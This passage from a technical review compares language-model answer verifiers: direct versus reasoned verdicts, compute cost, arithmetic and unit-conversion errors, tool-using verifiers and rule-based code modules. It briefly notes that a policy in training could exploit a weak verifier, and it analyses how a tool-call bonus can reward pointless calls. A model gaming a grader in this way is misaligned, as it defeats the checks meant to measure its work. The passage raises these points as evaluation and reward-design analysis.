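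ByteDance chose the 456 responses from cases that the direct verifier couldn't handle consistently, so they aren't typical. On the training examples, accuracy was above 98% for the direct verifier and above 99% for the reasoning one. This is consistent with the 16.6-point gain on the 456, which would raise overall accuracy by about 1 point if 6% of ordinary responses were as hard. ByteDance still judged the extra computation worthwhile, partly because a policy in training could exploit the direct verifier's weaknesses.

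The gain is also large for general models on VerifierBench. Liu and colleagues asked for direct verdicts and Zheng and colleagues allowed reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Reasoned | Tokens when reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1% | 85.6% | 1,858 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6% | 82.6% | 551 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.0% | 88.4% | 5,044 |

The two teams used different prompts, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But both also tested CompassVerifier-32B with direct verdicts and got similar results, 90.8% and 89.9%, so gains of 16 to 26 points are too large to dismiss as differences in measurement.

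### How SCI-Verifier learned to reason briefly

Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier from the 4B and 8B base versions of Qwen3, using about 14,000 examples and two stages.

1. **Fine-tuning on short reasoning.** Large models wrote reasoning for each example, and the team filtered it strictly. From reasoning models they kept only the closing summary, and from other models they dropped anything long or badly structured.
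2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verifier practised on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't do well by favouring one verdict. It earned a reward for a correct verdict and a penalty for a long one.

The penalty for an output of length *L* is

$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} \\ -\lambda\,\dfrac{L - L_{\max}}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & L_{\max} < L \le L_{\max} + L_{\text{buffer}} \\ -\infty & \text{beyond that} \end{cases}$$

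If the maximum were 400 tokens, the buffer 200 tokens and λ = 1, for example, an output of 500 tokens would lose 0.5.

The team then varied this recipe. Training on the same data without reasoning substantially lowered accuracy. Training on complete reasoning instead of the short version made outputs much longer without improving accuracy. Fine-tuning alone worked fairly well, but reinforcement learning directly on the base model worked badly. Using both stages gave the best results, especially across different benchmarks.

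SCI-Verifier-8B scores 93.0% on VerifierBench using 637 output tokens per verdict, and 90.3% on VerifyBench-Hard using 394. On SCI-VerifyBench it scores 86.3%, against 84.9% for GPT-5 and 78.0% for CompassVerifier-32B. The lead over CompassVerifier is doubtful, because Feng and colleagues measured that model at 85.3% on the same benchmark.

The design of SCI-VerifyBench also favours verifiers that reason. Its 2,500 items come mostly from cases on which five models disagreed, and 30% contain answers rewritten into equivalent forms, some of which require factorising or a Taylor expansion. Even GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics.

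### Why the results differ

Differences in training explain much of the conflict. A general model hasn't been trained to give one-word verdicts on equivalence, so writing out the comparison helps it much more. CompassVerifier was trained to make the comparison directly, so asking it to reason departs from its training. SCI-Verifier benefits from reasoning because it was trained to reason.

How much reasoning helps also depends on how difficult the cases are. If the response and the reference are both 480, reasoning can only add tokens or introduce a mistake. If the reference is 2¹⁹ and the response is 524288, the verifier needs to calculate. Reasoning will therefore help a lot on a benchmark with many cases of the second kind, but only a little on ordinary responses.

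Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a verifier better. On SCI-VerifyBench, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 4,601 tokens per verdict and scored 75.6%, while GPT-oss-120B wrote 110 and scored 81.2%. The models differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause, but the result is consistent with the finding that SCI-Verifier gained nothing from longer reasoning.

### What a million verdicts cost

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with *N* parameters, *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, one verdict takes about

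$$2N(I + O)$$

operations, plus some extra for very long inputs. The table applies this to a million verdicts from an 8B model. An input of 500 tokens allows for the instructions, question, reference and extracted answer. An input of 5,000 allows for a full response of the length in the four-subject VerifyBench. The prices are invented, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Output usually costs several times as much because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

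| Input tokens | Output tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | $50 |
| 500 | 100 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | $100 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $550 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | $500 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | $550 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1,000 |

When the verifier reads only an extracted answer, increasing its output from 1 token to 1,000 multiplies the cost by eleven. The same increase only doubles the cost when it reads a full response, and 100 tokens of reasoning add just 10%. A developer whose verifier reads full responses therefore saves little by requiring direct verdicts and would save far more by shortening the input.

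A verifier that writes more also takes longer, which prices don't reflect. At 50 tokens per second, a thousand tokens take 20 seconds. The delay hardly matters when scoring a benchmark overnight, but it can hold up a training run that needs the verdicts before its next step.

At Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o prices, a million verdicts would cost about $2,140 without reasoning and $3,290 with it. Reasoning adds only 54% because the input costs the same either way.

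### What a larger model adds

Model size matters most for direct verdicts on difficult answers. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier's accuracy rises from 85.0% at 3B to 87.5% at 7B and 90.8% at 32B. In Liu and colleagues' results by answer type, F1 on formulas rises from 57.4% with the smallest model to 71.4% with the largest. F1 on multiple choice rises only from 96.6% to 97.0%, so a 3B model is large enough for a multiple-choice benchmark.

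When models reason first, size seems to matter less. On SCI-VerifyBench, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 235 billion parameters score 74.4%, 74.5% and 75.6%. SCI-Verifier gains about 1 point on average when its size doubles. GPT-oss appears to be an exception, scoring 70.3% at 20B and 81.2% at 120B, but the 20B model reached 78.1% with the other prompt.

A small verifier that reasons can therefore replace a large one that doesn't. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on VerifyBench-Hard, SCI-Verifier-4B scores 88.9% using 470 output tokens, and CompassVerifier-32B scores 88.3% using one output token. For an input of 5,000 tokens, the small model needs about a seventh of the computation. It also needs much less memory, although each verdict may take longer.

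### Reasoning only about the uncertain cases

Because most cases are easy, a verifier could give a direct verdict first and reason only when its confidence is low. If the direct verdict is one token and 10% of responses go to a second pass that writes 500 tokens, the output averages only 51 tokens per response. The second pass also has to read the input again, unless the software has saved the earlier computation.

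This saves money only if the direct verifier's mistakes are among its uncertain cases. If it wrongly rejects √(7 + 4√3) as a match for 2 + √3 with high confidence, that answer is never rechecked. Before relying on this design, a developer should run the direct verifier on labelled responses and count how many of its mistakes fall below the confidence threshold. If many fall above it, training the verifier to write a short comparison every time is safer.

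## How the verifier's own arithmetic and reasoning limit it

A verifier that knows every convention can still give the wrong verdict if it gets a calculation wrong. xVerify and CompassVerifier both learned from carefully chosen examples, but Feng and colleagues argue that the models' own ability to reason and calculate still limits them, especially in heavy mathematics and in science questions with units.

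The claim is that examples teach a verifier which answers count as the same, but some verdicts also depend on a value the verifier must calculate each time. An example that matches 0.0694 kWh with 250,000 J teaches the verifier to convert units but doesn't supply the result of the next conversion. If the claim is right, training should remove fewer mistakes on numbers and formulas than on multiple-choice answers.

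### Comparisons that need a calculation

Each pair below requires more than reading the two answers.

| Reference | Response | What the verifier has to work out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√6 + √2)/4 | √(2 + √3)/2 | both equal 0.9659 | correct |
| 2.5 × 10⁵ J | 0.0694 kWh | 1 kWh is 3.6 × 10⁶ J | correct |
| a rise of 25 °C | 25 K | a difference is the same number in both units | correct |
| a temperature of 25 °C | 25 K | 25 °C is 298.15 K | incorrect |
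| 3.97 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | *hc*/λ, with λ = 500 nm | the values of *h* and *c*, then the quotient | correct |
| 17 words in alphabetical order | the same words with two neighbours swapped | whether every position matches | incorrect |

Squaring either of the two closed forms in the first row gives (2 + √3)/4, although they look unrelated. If the plus sign in the reference were a minus, the expression would look almost the same but equal only 0.2588.

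A verifier can easily make a mistake when converting 250,000 joules to kilowatt-hours. Dividing by 3,600, the number of joules in a watt-hour, gives 69.4 watt-hours, which must then be divided by 1,000. A verifier that skips the second division will reject the correct answer, 0.0694 kWh, and accept 69.4 kWh, which is a thousand times too large.

The temperature rows need hardly any arithmetic, but the verifier has to tell from the question whether 25 °C is a temperature or a change in temperature. A program that always adds 273.15 would get the change wrong. In the photon-energy row, the verifier has to recognise that *h* is Planck's constant, not a height, and recall its value. Feng and colleagues name substituting constants and handling matrices of several hundred entries as tasks that language-model verifiers often get wrong.

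The word list comes from VerifierBench. The response puts "octennial" before "ocean" and gets the other 15 words right, so a verifier that doesn't check the list word by word will probably accept the response.

One of Feng and colleagues' physics examples, on the exact time a block takes to slide down a movable wedge, combines several of these difficulties. The reference is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds and the response is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5. It is hard to see that these differ without evaluating them, which gives about 3.44 for the reference and 4.89 for the response. Just before its final answer, the response also gives √(8/(5 − 2.5√3)), or about 3.46. This expression leaves out the wedge's acceleration but is within 0.4% of the reference. A verifier that extracted it instead of the final answer and allowed a 1% tolerance would accept a wrong answer.

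### What a direct verdict has to compute in one pass

A language model sends each token through a fixed number of layers. To give a direct verdict on a unit conversion, it has to recall the conversion factor, divide and compare before it writes anything, and it gets no extra layers for a harder calculation.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models with and without written reasoning. Almost all were perfect at comparing and sorting numbers, and models without reasoning also did very well at addition and averages. On multiplication, division and powers, no model without reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close its answers were to the correct ones. Converting units and calculating with physical constants depend on these operations.

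Language models can have difficulty even comparing two numbers when the notation differs. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The mixed notation and the models' small size probably explain why these results are much worse than the near-perfect comparisons in the other paper.

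The models did have some information about the sizes. Yuchi and colleagues could estimate a number from the models' internal activity to within about 2.3% in simple synthetic text and 19% in scientific papers. An estimate this accurate could reveal that 69.4 kWh is a thousand times too large. But it is too coarse for a 1% tolerance, since 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, which is within its error.

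### Where written steps still slip

Writing out the steps helps, but models can still make mistakes in them. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on adding two whole numbers, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model except a version of Gemini that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some mistakes by 20 digits.

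Two kinds of mistake account for 63% of GPT-5's addition errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In the first, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. In the second, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three.

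A verifier seldom has to add 20-digit numbers, and with a 1% tolerance only the first few digits matter. These models also date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors behave roughly like independent accidents, which suggests how errors could build up in any long comparison. If each of *n* steps fails with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all correctly is

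$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a verifier misreads one item in a thousand, it has a 98% chance of reading 17 words without an error, but only a 74% chance of doing the same for a 300-entry matrix.

Longer reasoning can make a calculation more reliable, but models in *Efficient numeracy* used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, while SCI-Verifier uses about 500 for a whole verdict. A verifier trained to be brief may have too few tokens to multiply exactly, although an estimate to three figures is often enough.

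A verifier that uses a program for the arithmetic can still set up the calculation wrongly. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the reference is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole and the response is −7.00 kilojoules per mole. Their verifier enters 7.0 into a conversion program, without the minus sign. The program correctly returns 4.37 × 10²², and the verifier rejects the response because this differs from the reference. That verdict is right, but if the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², the same mistake would have led the verifier to accept an answer with the wrong sign.

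### When the verifier relies on its own answer

A verifier that is allowed to reason may start solving the problem itself. If its solution is wrong, it may reject a correct response that differs from that solution, or accept a wrong response that contains the same mistake.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Its experiments cover factual questions, so they don't show how often this happens with calculations. The problem can be uncommon with ordinary references. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error, and it was of this kind. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference concerned who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response correctly said that the two characters have no names, and the judge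 accepted it because it was true. With only 30 verdicts checked, the real error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

Liu et al. and Feng et al. both instruct their verifiers not to work out a new answer. This is sensible, but the verifier still has to calculate. Even without solving the original wedge problem, it has to evaluate or simplify the two closed forms to compare them.

### A ceiling on accuracy

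A simple formula shows how much calculation errors matter. Suppose a share *p* of the cases needs a calculation. If the verifier is right on a share $a_1$ of those and $a_0$ of the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$(1 - p)\,a_0 + p\,a_1$$

For illustration, let *p* = 0.25, $a_0$ = 0.97 and $a_1$ = 0.75. The accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 91.5%. If $a_1$ rises to 0.90, the accuracy rises to 95.25%, and the share of wrong verdicts falls by almost half, from 8.5% to 4.75%.

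Perfecting the other cases would help less. With $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1$ still at 0.75, overall accuracy is 93.75%. However well the verifier has learned the conventions, its overall accuracy can't exceed $1 - p(1 - a_1)$.

The same verifier can score very differently on two datasets because *p* depends on the dataset. The verifier in the example would score about 97% on a multiple-choice test, where *p* is close to zero, and 83.8% on a physics set where 60% of the cases need a calculation.

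CompassVerifier-32B's results on VerifierBench can be used to estimate this limit. Numbers and formulas make up 777 of the 2,817 items, so *p* is about 0.28. The verifier is right on 80.5% of those and 93.8% of the rest, so just over a quarter of the items produce more than half of its mistakes. Its ceiling, the accuracy it would reach with no mistakes on the rest, is about 94.6%. The estimate is rough because some numbers can be matched without a calculation and some answers with several parts need one.

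### What training fixes and what it leaves

Liu and colleagues' results also test the claim about training. CompassVerifier-32B is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, so comparing it with the general Qwen2.5-32B model shows roughly which mistakes the training removed. Both models gave direct verdicts. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Answer type | Items | Qwen2.5-32B | CompassVerifier-32B | Mistakes removed |
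|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 55.8% | 96.2% | 91% |
| Yes or no | 46 | 58.7% | 95.7% | 90% |
| Several parts | 281 | 65.8% | 93.6% | 81% |
| Short text | 354 | 61.3% | 88.4% | 70% |
| Sequence | 468 | 80.6% | 93.2% | 65% |
| Number | 434 | 56.7% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Formula | 343 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 51% |

Training removed about nine in ten mistakes on multiple choice but only half of those on formulas. For the 7B models, the figures were 88% and 38%. The untrained models scored unusually low because Liu and colleagues selected items on which Qwen2.5 models disagreed, but that selection affects every row.

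The results by subject fit the same explanation. CompassVerifier-32B's F1 is 94.8% on knowledge questions, 90.3% on general reasoning, 84.7% on science and 80.8% on mathematics. A larger model doesn't close the gap, since accuracy on mathematics is lower than accuracy on knowledge by 11.6 points for the 3B model, 13.4 for the 7B and 11.0 for the 32B.

Verifiers had some of their lowest F1 scores on sequences. Liu and colleagues note that no baseline similar in size to their CompassVerifier-7B exceeded 40%, while their model reached 67.1%. The much larger general models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 reached 50.4% and 54.1%. These scores are low partly because few of the sequences are correct, only 10% to 15% judging by the published figures. A verifier that rejected every sequence would therefore be 85% to 90% accurate, so GPT-4.1's accuracy of 88.3% is no evidence that it can compare sequences.

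### Small trained verifiers against larger models

Calculation is probably not the only limit on how well a model verifies formulas. GPT-4.1 is more capable than a 3B verifier, but its F1 on formulas is 22.9%, against 57.4% for CompassVerifier-3B. Their accuracies are almost identical, at 68.6% and 68.8%.

The two measures together reveal how the models differ. If a verifier makes *E* mistakes and has an F1 of *F*, the number of right answers it accepted is

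$$\frac{E\,F}{2(1 - F)}$$

The results for all the models together imply that between 93 and 119 of the 343 formulas are correct. GPT-4.1 accepted about 16 of these and CompassVerifier-3B about 72. GPT-4.1's *J* is therefore only 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for CompassVerifier-3B. In direct verdicts, GPT-4.1 rejected almost every formula that looked different from the reference.

A 3B model is unlikely to be better at arithmetic than GPT-4.1, so training must have taught it something else. It probably learned not to reject an answer just because it looks unfamiliar, and its training included thousands of common rewrites, such as √8 for 2√2. Examples can therefore teach a model not only what to compare but also frequent equivalences, which it then recognises without calculating. But CompassVerifier-32B, with the same training and ten times the size, still gets a fifth of the formulas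 wrong.

Grading conventions also explain part of the difference. On answers with several parts, GPT-4.1 is right 68.3% of the time and CompassVerifier-32B 93.6%. Many of these cases depend on whether a response may give its answers in different places. CompassVerifier's training examples settle this, while a general model has to infer the rule without them.

The science benchmark from Zheng and colleagues has the same mixture of causes. Physics is the hardest of its five subjects for all 18 verifiers they tested.

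| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 83.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 89.0% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 94.4% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and physics to the transformations needed to compare the answers. SCI-Verifier-8B beats GPT-5 by 5 points in both subjects, which suggests that a small model can learn these transformations. But its training data came from the same collection process as the benchmark, so it may also have learned the annotators' conventions. The annotators accepted two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other, but a truncated Taylor expansion only approximates the original expression. GPT-5 may have rejected some of these expansions because it applied a stricter standard, rather than because it made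 a mistake in the algebra.

### What the error table can support

Feng and colleagues' list of errors is the most direct attempt to count calculation mistakes. It covers the disputed responses they collected for training.

| Category | Share | How the paper describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 25.1% | the final number is wrong |
| Comparison | 19.6% | the response, such as a sequence, doesn't match the reference exactly |
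| Format | 16.1% | the answer breaks the required format |
| Incomplete answer | 16.0% | some required answers are missing |
| Rounding or endpoints | 7.8% | wrong rounding, or a wrongly open or closed interval |
| Defective question or reference | 6.0% | the fault lies in the question or reference |
| Simplification | 2.9% | the answer isn't in simplest form, or the simplification is wrong |
| Eight others | 6.5% | refusals, broken output and similar faults |

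Feng and colleagues conclude that calculation is the largest cause of verification failures, but the table is weak evidence for that because most of its descriptions are about faults in the response, not in the verifier's work. If a verifier accepts a response with the wrong number, the case fits "calculation" even if the verifier only read the wrong line. If a verifier miscalculates and rejects a right answer, the case doesn't fit, because the response's number is correct.

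A model, Qwen3-32B, also assigned the categories. It received the question, the response, the reference and two verdicts, one treated as right and the other as wrong. According to the printed prompt, each verdict was only the word "Correct" or "Incorrect", so Qwen3-32B had no verifier reasoning to inspect and could only guess why the verifier had failed. The table shows that disputes often involve numbers and long answers, but it can't show that miscalculation caused a quarter of them.

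### How far newer models have moved the limit

Zhao and colleagues' results give a better estimate of how often a newer model, GPT-5.4-Mini, is wrong on each kind of case when it works alone. Their code modules always agreed with the benchmarks' labels, so each verdict the modules corrected was an error by the model.

| Kind of case | Cases decided by code | GPT-5.4-Mini wrong | GPT-5.4-Mini accuracy |
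|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and fixed verdicts | 1,016 | 20 | 98.0% |
| Finding the final answer | 540 | 15 | 97.2% |
| Text strings and sequences | 220 | 11 | 95.0% |
| Numbers and units | 369 | 22 | 94.0% |
| Symbolic mathematics and intervals | 175 | 19 | 89.1% |
| Boundary and format cases | 138 | 24 | 82.6% |
| Invalid or conflicting responses | 207 | 38 | 81.6% |

Calculation is still harder for this model than multiple choice, but it is no longer the main problem. Numbers, units, symbolic mathematics and sequences account for 52 of the 149 mistakes (35%). Accuracy is lowest on broken, contradictory or oddly formatted responses, where a correct verdict depends mostly on having a clear rule.

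The estimate is probably too favourable for hard calculations, because it comes from cases that simple code could decide. A comparison that needs a Taylor expansion would normally be left to the model. The figures also come from a small commercial model, and a larger one might make fewer mistakes.

Verifiers that give direct verdicts, without writing out any reasoning, may improve more slowly than those that reason first. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning, and finds that it has doubled about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling every 182 days for models that could write out their reasoning. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Redwood Research attributes most of the progress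 since GPT-4 to written reasoning and not to more computation in a single pass. A developer who replaces an old direct verifier with a newer one should therefore test the new one separately on cases that need a calculation, because a better overall score may come mostly from easier cases.

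## Adding a calculator, a unit converter or tested code

A verifier that calculates badly can use a program to do the calculation. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) proposed this for small models, which struggled with numerical checks even after learning from larger verifiers. Two later systems apply the idea to checking answers against a reference. CoSineVerifier, published in December 2025, is a model that can write and run a short program before it gives a verdict. AutoVerifier, published in August 2026, first runs code that has already passed a large test, and calls a model only when the code gives no verdict. The two are almost equally accurate, but they make different mistakes and suit different kinds of answer.

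### A calculator for the wedge problem

CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. It reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then decides whether to use either tool. To call one, it writes a program or gives a value, its unit and the target unit, then pauses. Separate software runs the request in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the harm from faulty code) and adds the result to the text. The model then continues to its verdict.

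Feng and colleagues show this with their wedge problem, in which a 100 g block slides down a 10 kg wedge. The slope is 30° and the coefficient of friction is 1/2. To compare the two closed forms, the verifier wrote a program equivalent to this one:

```python
from math import sqrt
response  = 8 * sqrt(5 + 2.5*sqrt(3)) / 5
reference = sqrt(1604 * (2 + sqrt(3)) / 505)
print(response, reference)      # 4.887 and 3.443
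```

The numbers differ by more than a second, so the verifier correctly rejected the response.

The verdict still depended on which expression the verifier copied. The response's earlier expression, √(8/(5 − 2.5√3)), is about 3.456 and simplifies to 4√2 · √(5 + 2.5√3)/5. The response wrote 8 in place of 4√2, which made the time √2 times too long. CoSineVerifier's rounding rule would reject even the earlier expression, because 3.46 is not 3.44. The reward in *Physics-R1* (2026), a project on olympiad physics, allows a 1% error and would accept it.

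Ignoring the wedge's acceleration barely changes the time here because the wedge is a hundred times heavier than the block. With a 1 kg wedge, the same mistake would make the time almost 5% too long, and a check with a 1% tolerance would catch it.

The reference seems to be slightly wrong too. If *r* is the block's mass divided by the wedge's, the equations of motion give the block an acceleration down the slope of

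$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)\,\frac{1 + r}{1 + r\sin\theta(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)}$$

This acceleration is 0.676 m/s², which gives a time of 3.439 seconds over the 4-metre slope. The reference answer matches the same formula with sin²θ in the denominator, which leaves friction out of the wedge's motion. The program prints the reference to 16 decimal places, but only the first three digits are right. A verifier that required exact agreement would reject a correct solution to this problem, and a better calculator would make that rejection more certain.

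### Teaching a model to use the tools

Small general models don't use tools well without training. Feng and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but this made the model worse because it couldn't call tools properly. They therefore trained it in two stages.

1. **Fine-tuning on short examples.** The team collected records of real tool use and kept those that ended in a correct verdict. They removed the model's private reasoning and dropped anything longer than 200 tokens. During training, the loss skips the text that the tools return, so the model learns to write requests without also learning to imitate an interpreter's output.
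2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model then practised on 9,456 difficult examples that o3 had written and the fine-tuned model had judged wrongly. It gave eight verdicts on each, and training favoured those with higher rewards.

The paper gives two sizes for the fine-tuning set. The main text gives 29,339 examples of tool use. The appendix lists 8,523 examples, of which 2,500 use Python, 1,500 use the unit converter, 3,000 use no tool and 1,523 cover rare errors. The examples without a tool show the model when a call is unnecessary.

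Without the fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply and the model often got stuck calling tools over and over. Removing either the reinforcement learning or the synthetic examples also lowered accuracy. On cases where the model used a tool, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0%.

### A reward that pays for every call

The reward for a correct verdict is 1. The model gets another 0.5 if it was correct and used a tool, and loses 0.5 if it was wrong and didn't use one.

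| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

The first column is always 0.5 higher than the second, so the model earns the same bonus for calling a tool whether or not its verdict is right. Suppose the model is right with probability $a_t$ when it uses a tool and $a_n$ when it doesn't. Its average rewards are $1.5a_t$ and $1.5a_n - 0.5$, so a call pays whenever

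$$a_t > a_n - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

On a multiple-choice question that the model judges correctly 97% of the time, calling a tool would increase the expected reward even if it cut accuracy to 65%. One pointless call earns the bonus, and the reward includes no penalty for further calls.

The bonus can even make correct verdicts less likely. Suppose that, of eight verdicts on one example, five are correct with a tool, two are correct without one, and one is wrong with a tool. The average reward is 1.19, but the two correct verdicts without a tool earn only 1. Their advantage is therefore about −0.38, so training discourages them.

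Yet the finished model doesn't seem to overuse tools. Its model card, *CoSineVerifier Tool 4B*, reports calls in only about 10% of cases and lists this as a limitation. The training algorithm probably helps prevent overuse, because it discards any example on which all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, so the model never gets the bonus on the easiest cases, where a call is least useful. The 3,000 fine-tuning examples without a tool may also help prevent it.

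*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) describes models that call tools too rarely, call them too often, or reason at length about a result they already have. A developer who reuses Feng and colleagues' reward could give the bonus only on examples that need a calculation, and subtract a small amount from the reward for each call.

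### How much the calculator adds

CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B is 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than its starting model while producing about a ninth as much output. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (starting model) | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 870 |
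| CoSineVerifier-4B (direct verdict) | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 1 |
| o3 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 207 |

The tools can explain only part of this gain. On VerifyBench-Hard, the tool-using model scores 6.5 points higher than the direct verifier of the same size. If it calls a tool in 10% of cases there too, the tool would have to correct the verdict in about two thirds of those cases to explain the whole lead. Short written reasoning, reinforcement learning and a newer starting model probably explain much of it.

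If a tenth of cases involve a tool call, the rise from 76.9% to 90.0% in accuracy on those cases adds only about 1.3 points to overall accuracy. The model may not be writing better programs, since accuracy on tool-using cases would also rise if the bonus led it to call tools on easier cases.

Running the finished model with its tools switched off would separate these effects. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes such a test for a verifier that checks mathematical solutions without a reference answer. Without any tool, the verifier performed substantially better than its base model, and adding Python improved it further on both datasets tested.

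The tools hardly slow the verifier, which matters if it supplies rewards during training. Feng and colleagues timed it on 1,000 prompts with four A800 GPUs and found no significant delay from the tool calls. The sandbox ran the wedge program in 0.03 seconds, while generating 95 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes about 2 seconds. A difficult symbolic simplification can take far longer, so the sandbox needs a time limit.

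### Turning repeated mistakes into code

CoSineVerifier writes a new program for each calculation. AutoVerifier instead uses programs that its developers wrote in advance, based on mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues start with a prompted model, GPT-5.4-Mini, and improve only the system around it.

In each round, they run the current system on 5,000 labelled examples and collect its wrong verdicts. Software groups these by the type of answer and the type of mistake. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then writes a "rule card" for each recurring group. The card behind the rule that accepts 6.79 for a torque of 6.79 N·m would look roughly like this:

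```
APPLIES WHEN    the question fixes the unit and the response
                ends with a single number
COMPARES        that number with the number in the reference
NO VERDICT IF   there are several final numbers, an unsupported
                unit, or an expression it can't read
MUST NOT PASS   a number outside the tolerance; a correct
                intermediate value followed by a different answer
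```

If fixed code can apply the rule, GPT-5.5 writes a module that returns correct, incorrect or no verdict. If the rule needs judgement, it becomes advice in the model's prompt instead. For example, deciding whether two names refer to the same person can require knowledge that a short program doesn't contain.

After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues froze the code and the prompt. The modules contain 63 tested behaviours and run in a fixed order. The system stops as soon as a module returns a verdict, so neither the later modules nor the model can change it.

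After the first five rounds, the modules could decide 1,840 of the 5,000 examples, and later rounds raised the total to 2,109. The first five covered matching final answers, multiple choice, yes/no answers, numbers and formulas. The later ones added narrower rules, such as one that keeps capital letters in a plant's genotype.

### The test for a new rule

A new module has to pass four checks before it joins the system.

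- It gives the right verdict on the examples it was written for.
- It doesn't give a wrong verdict on similar examples with a different answer, unit or interval endpoint.
- It decides some cases that the existing modules don't.
- It adds no wrong verdicts when the whole system runs on all 5,000 examples again.

Zhao and colleagues call the last check replay. Together, the checks let the code decide as many cases as possible while allowing no known mistakes. A module that gives no verdict always passes replay, so the only drawback of a cautious rule is an extra call to the model.

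Passing the examples a rule was written for is weak evidence that the rule works. When Zhao and colleagues checked 186 saved candidates against only those examples, 95 passed. These 95 made at least 36 errors in replay and failed on 286 of the similar examples. Code written by a strong model needs testing beyond its original examples as much as code written by a person does.

Zero errors on 5,000 examples is also weaker evidence for a single rule than it sounds, because each of the 63 rules decides only about 33 examples on average. A rule that makes no mistakes in 33 independent cases could still be wrong almost 9% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. The benchmarks provide better evidence for the modules as a group, since the 2,665 decisions contained no disagreements, which puts the overall rate below about 0.15%.

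The construction examples contain no exact copies of benchmark questions. A looser search found 84 examples that closely matched a benchmark item in both question and reference, so a little familiarity with the benchmark may remain. None of the 84 also matched in the response.

### Which rules raise accuracy

AutoVerifier averages 93.05% across the four benchmarks, about 2 points higher than GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts. The improved prompt adds 0.26 points and the code adds 1.76. The gain is largest on SCI-VerifyBench, at 3.1 points, and smallest on VerifyBench, at 0.6.

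Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of each group of rules by removing it and using the model's verdicts on the cases that group had decided. The last column divides the resulting loss by the number of those cases.

| Removed group | Fall in average accuracy, in points | Fall per 100 cases decided |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or conflicting responses | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Multiple choice and fixed verdicts | 0.33 | 0.03 |
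| Numbers and units | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Boundary and format cases | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Symbolic mathematics and intervals | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Finding the final answer | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Text strings and sequences | 0.13 | 0.06 |

No single group of rules accounts for most of the gain. The rules for numbers, symbolic mathematics and sequences together contribute only about a third of it. The multiple-choice rules avoid the most model calls but add little accuracy per case.

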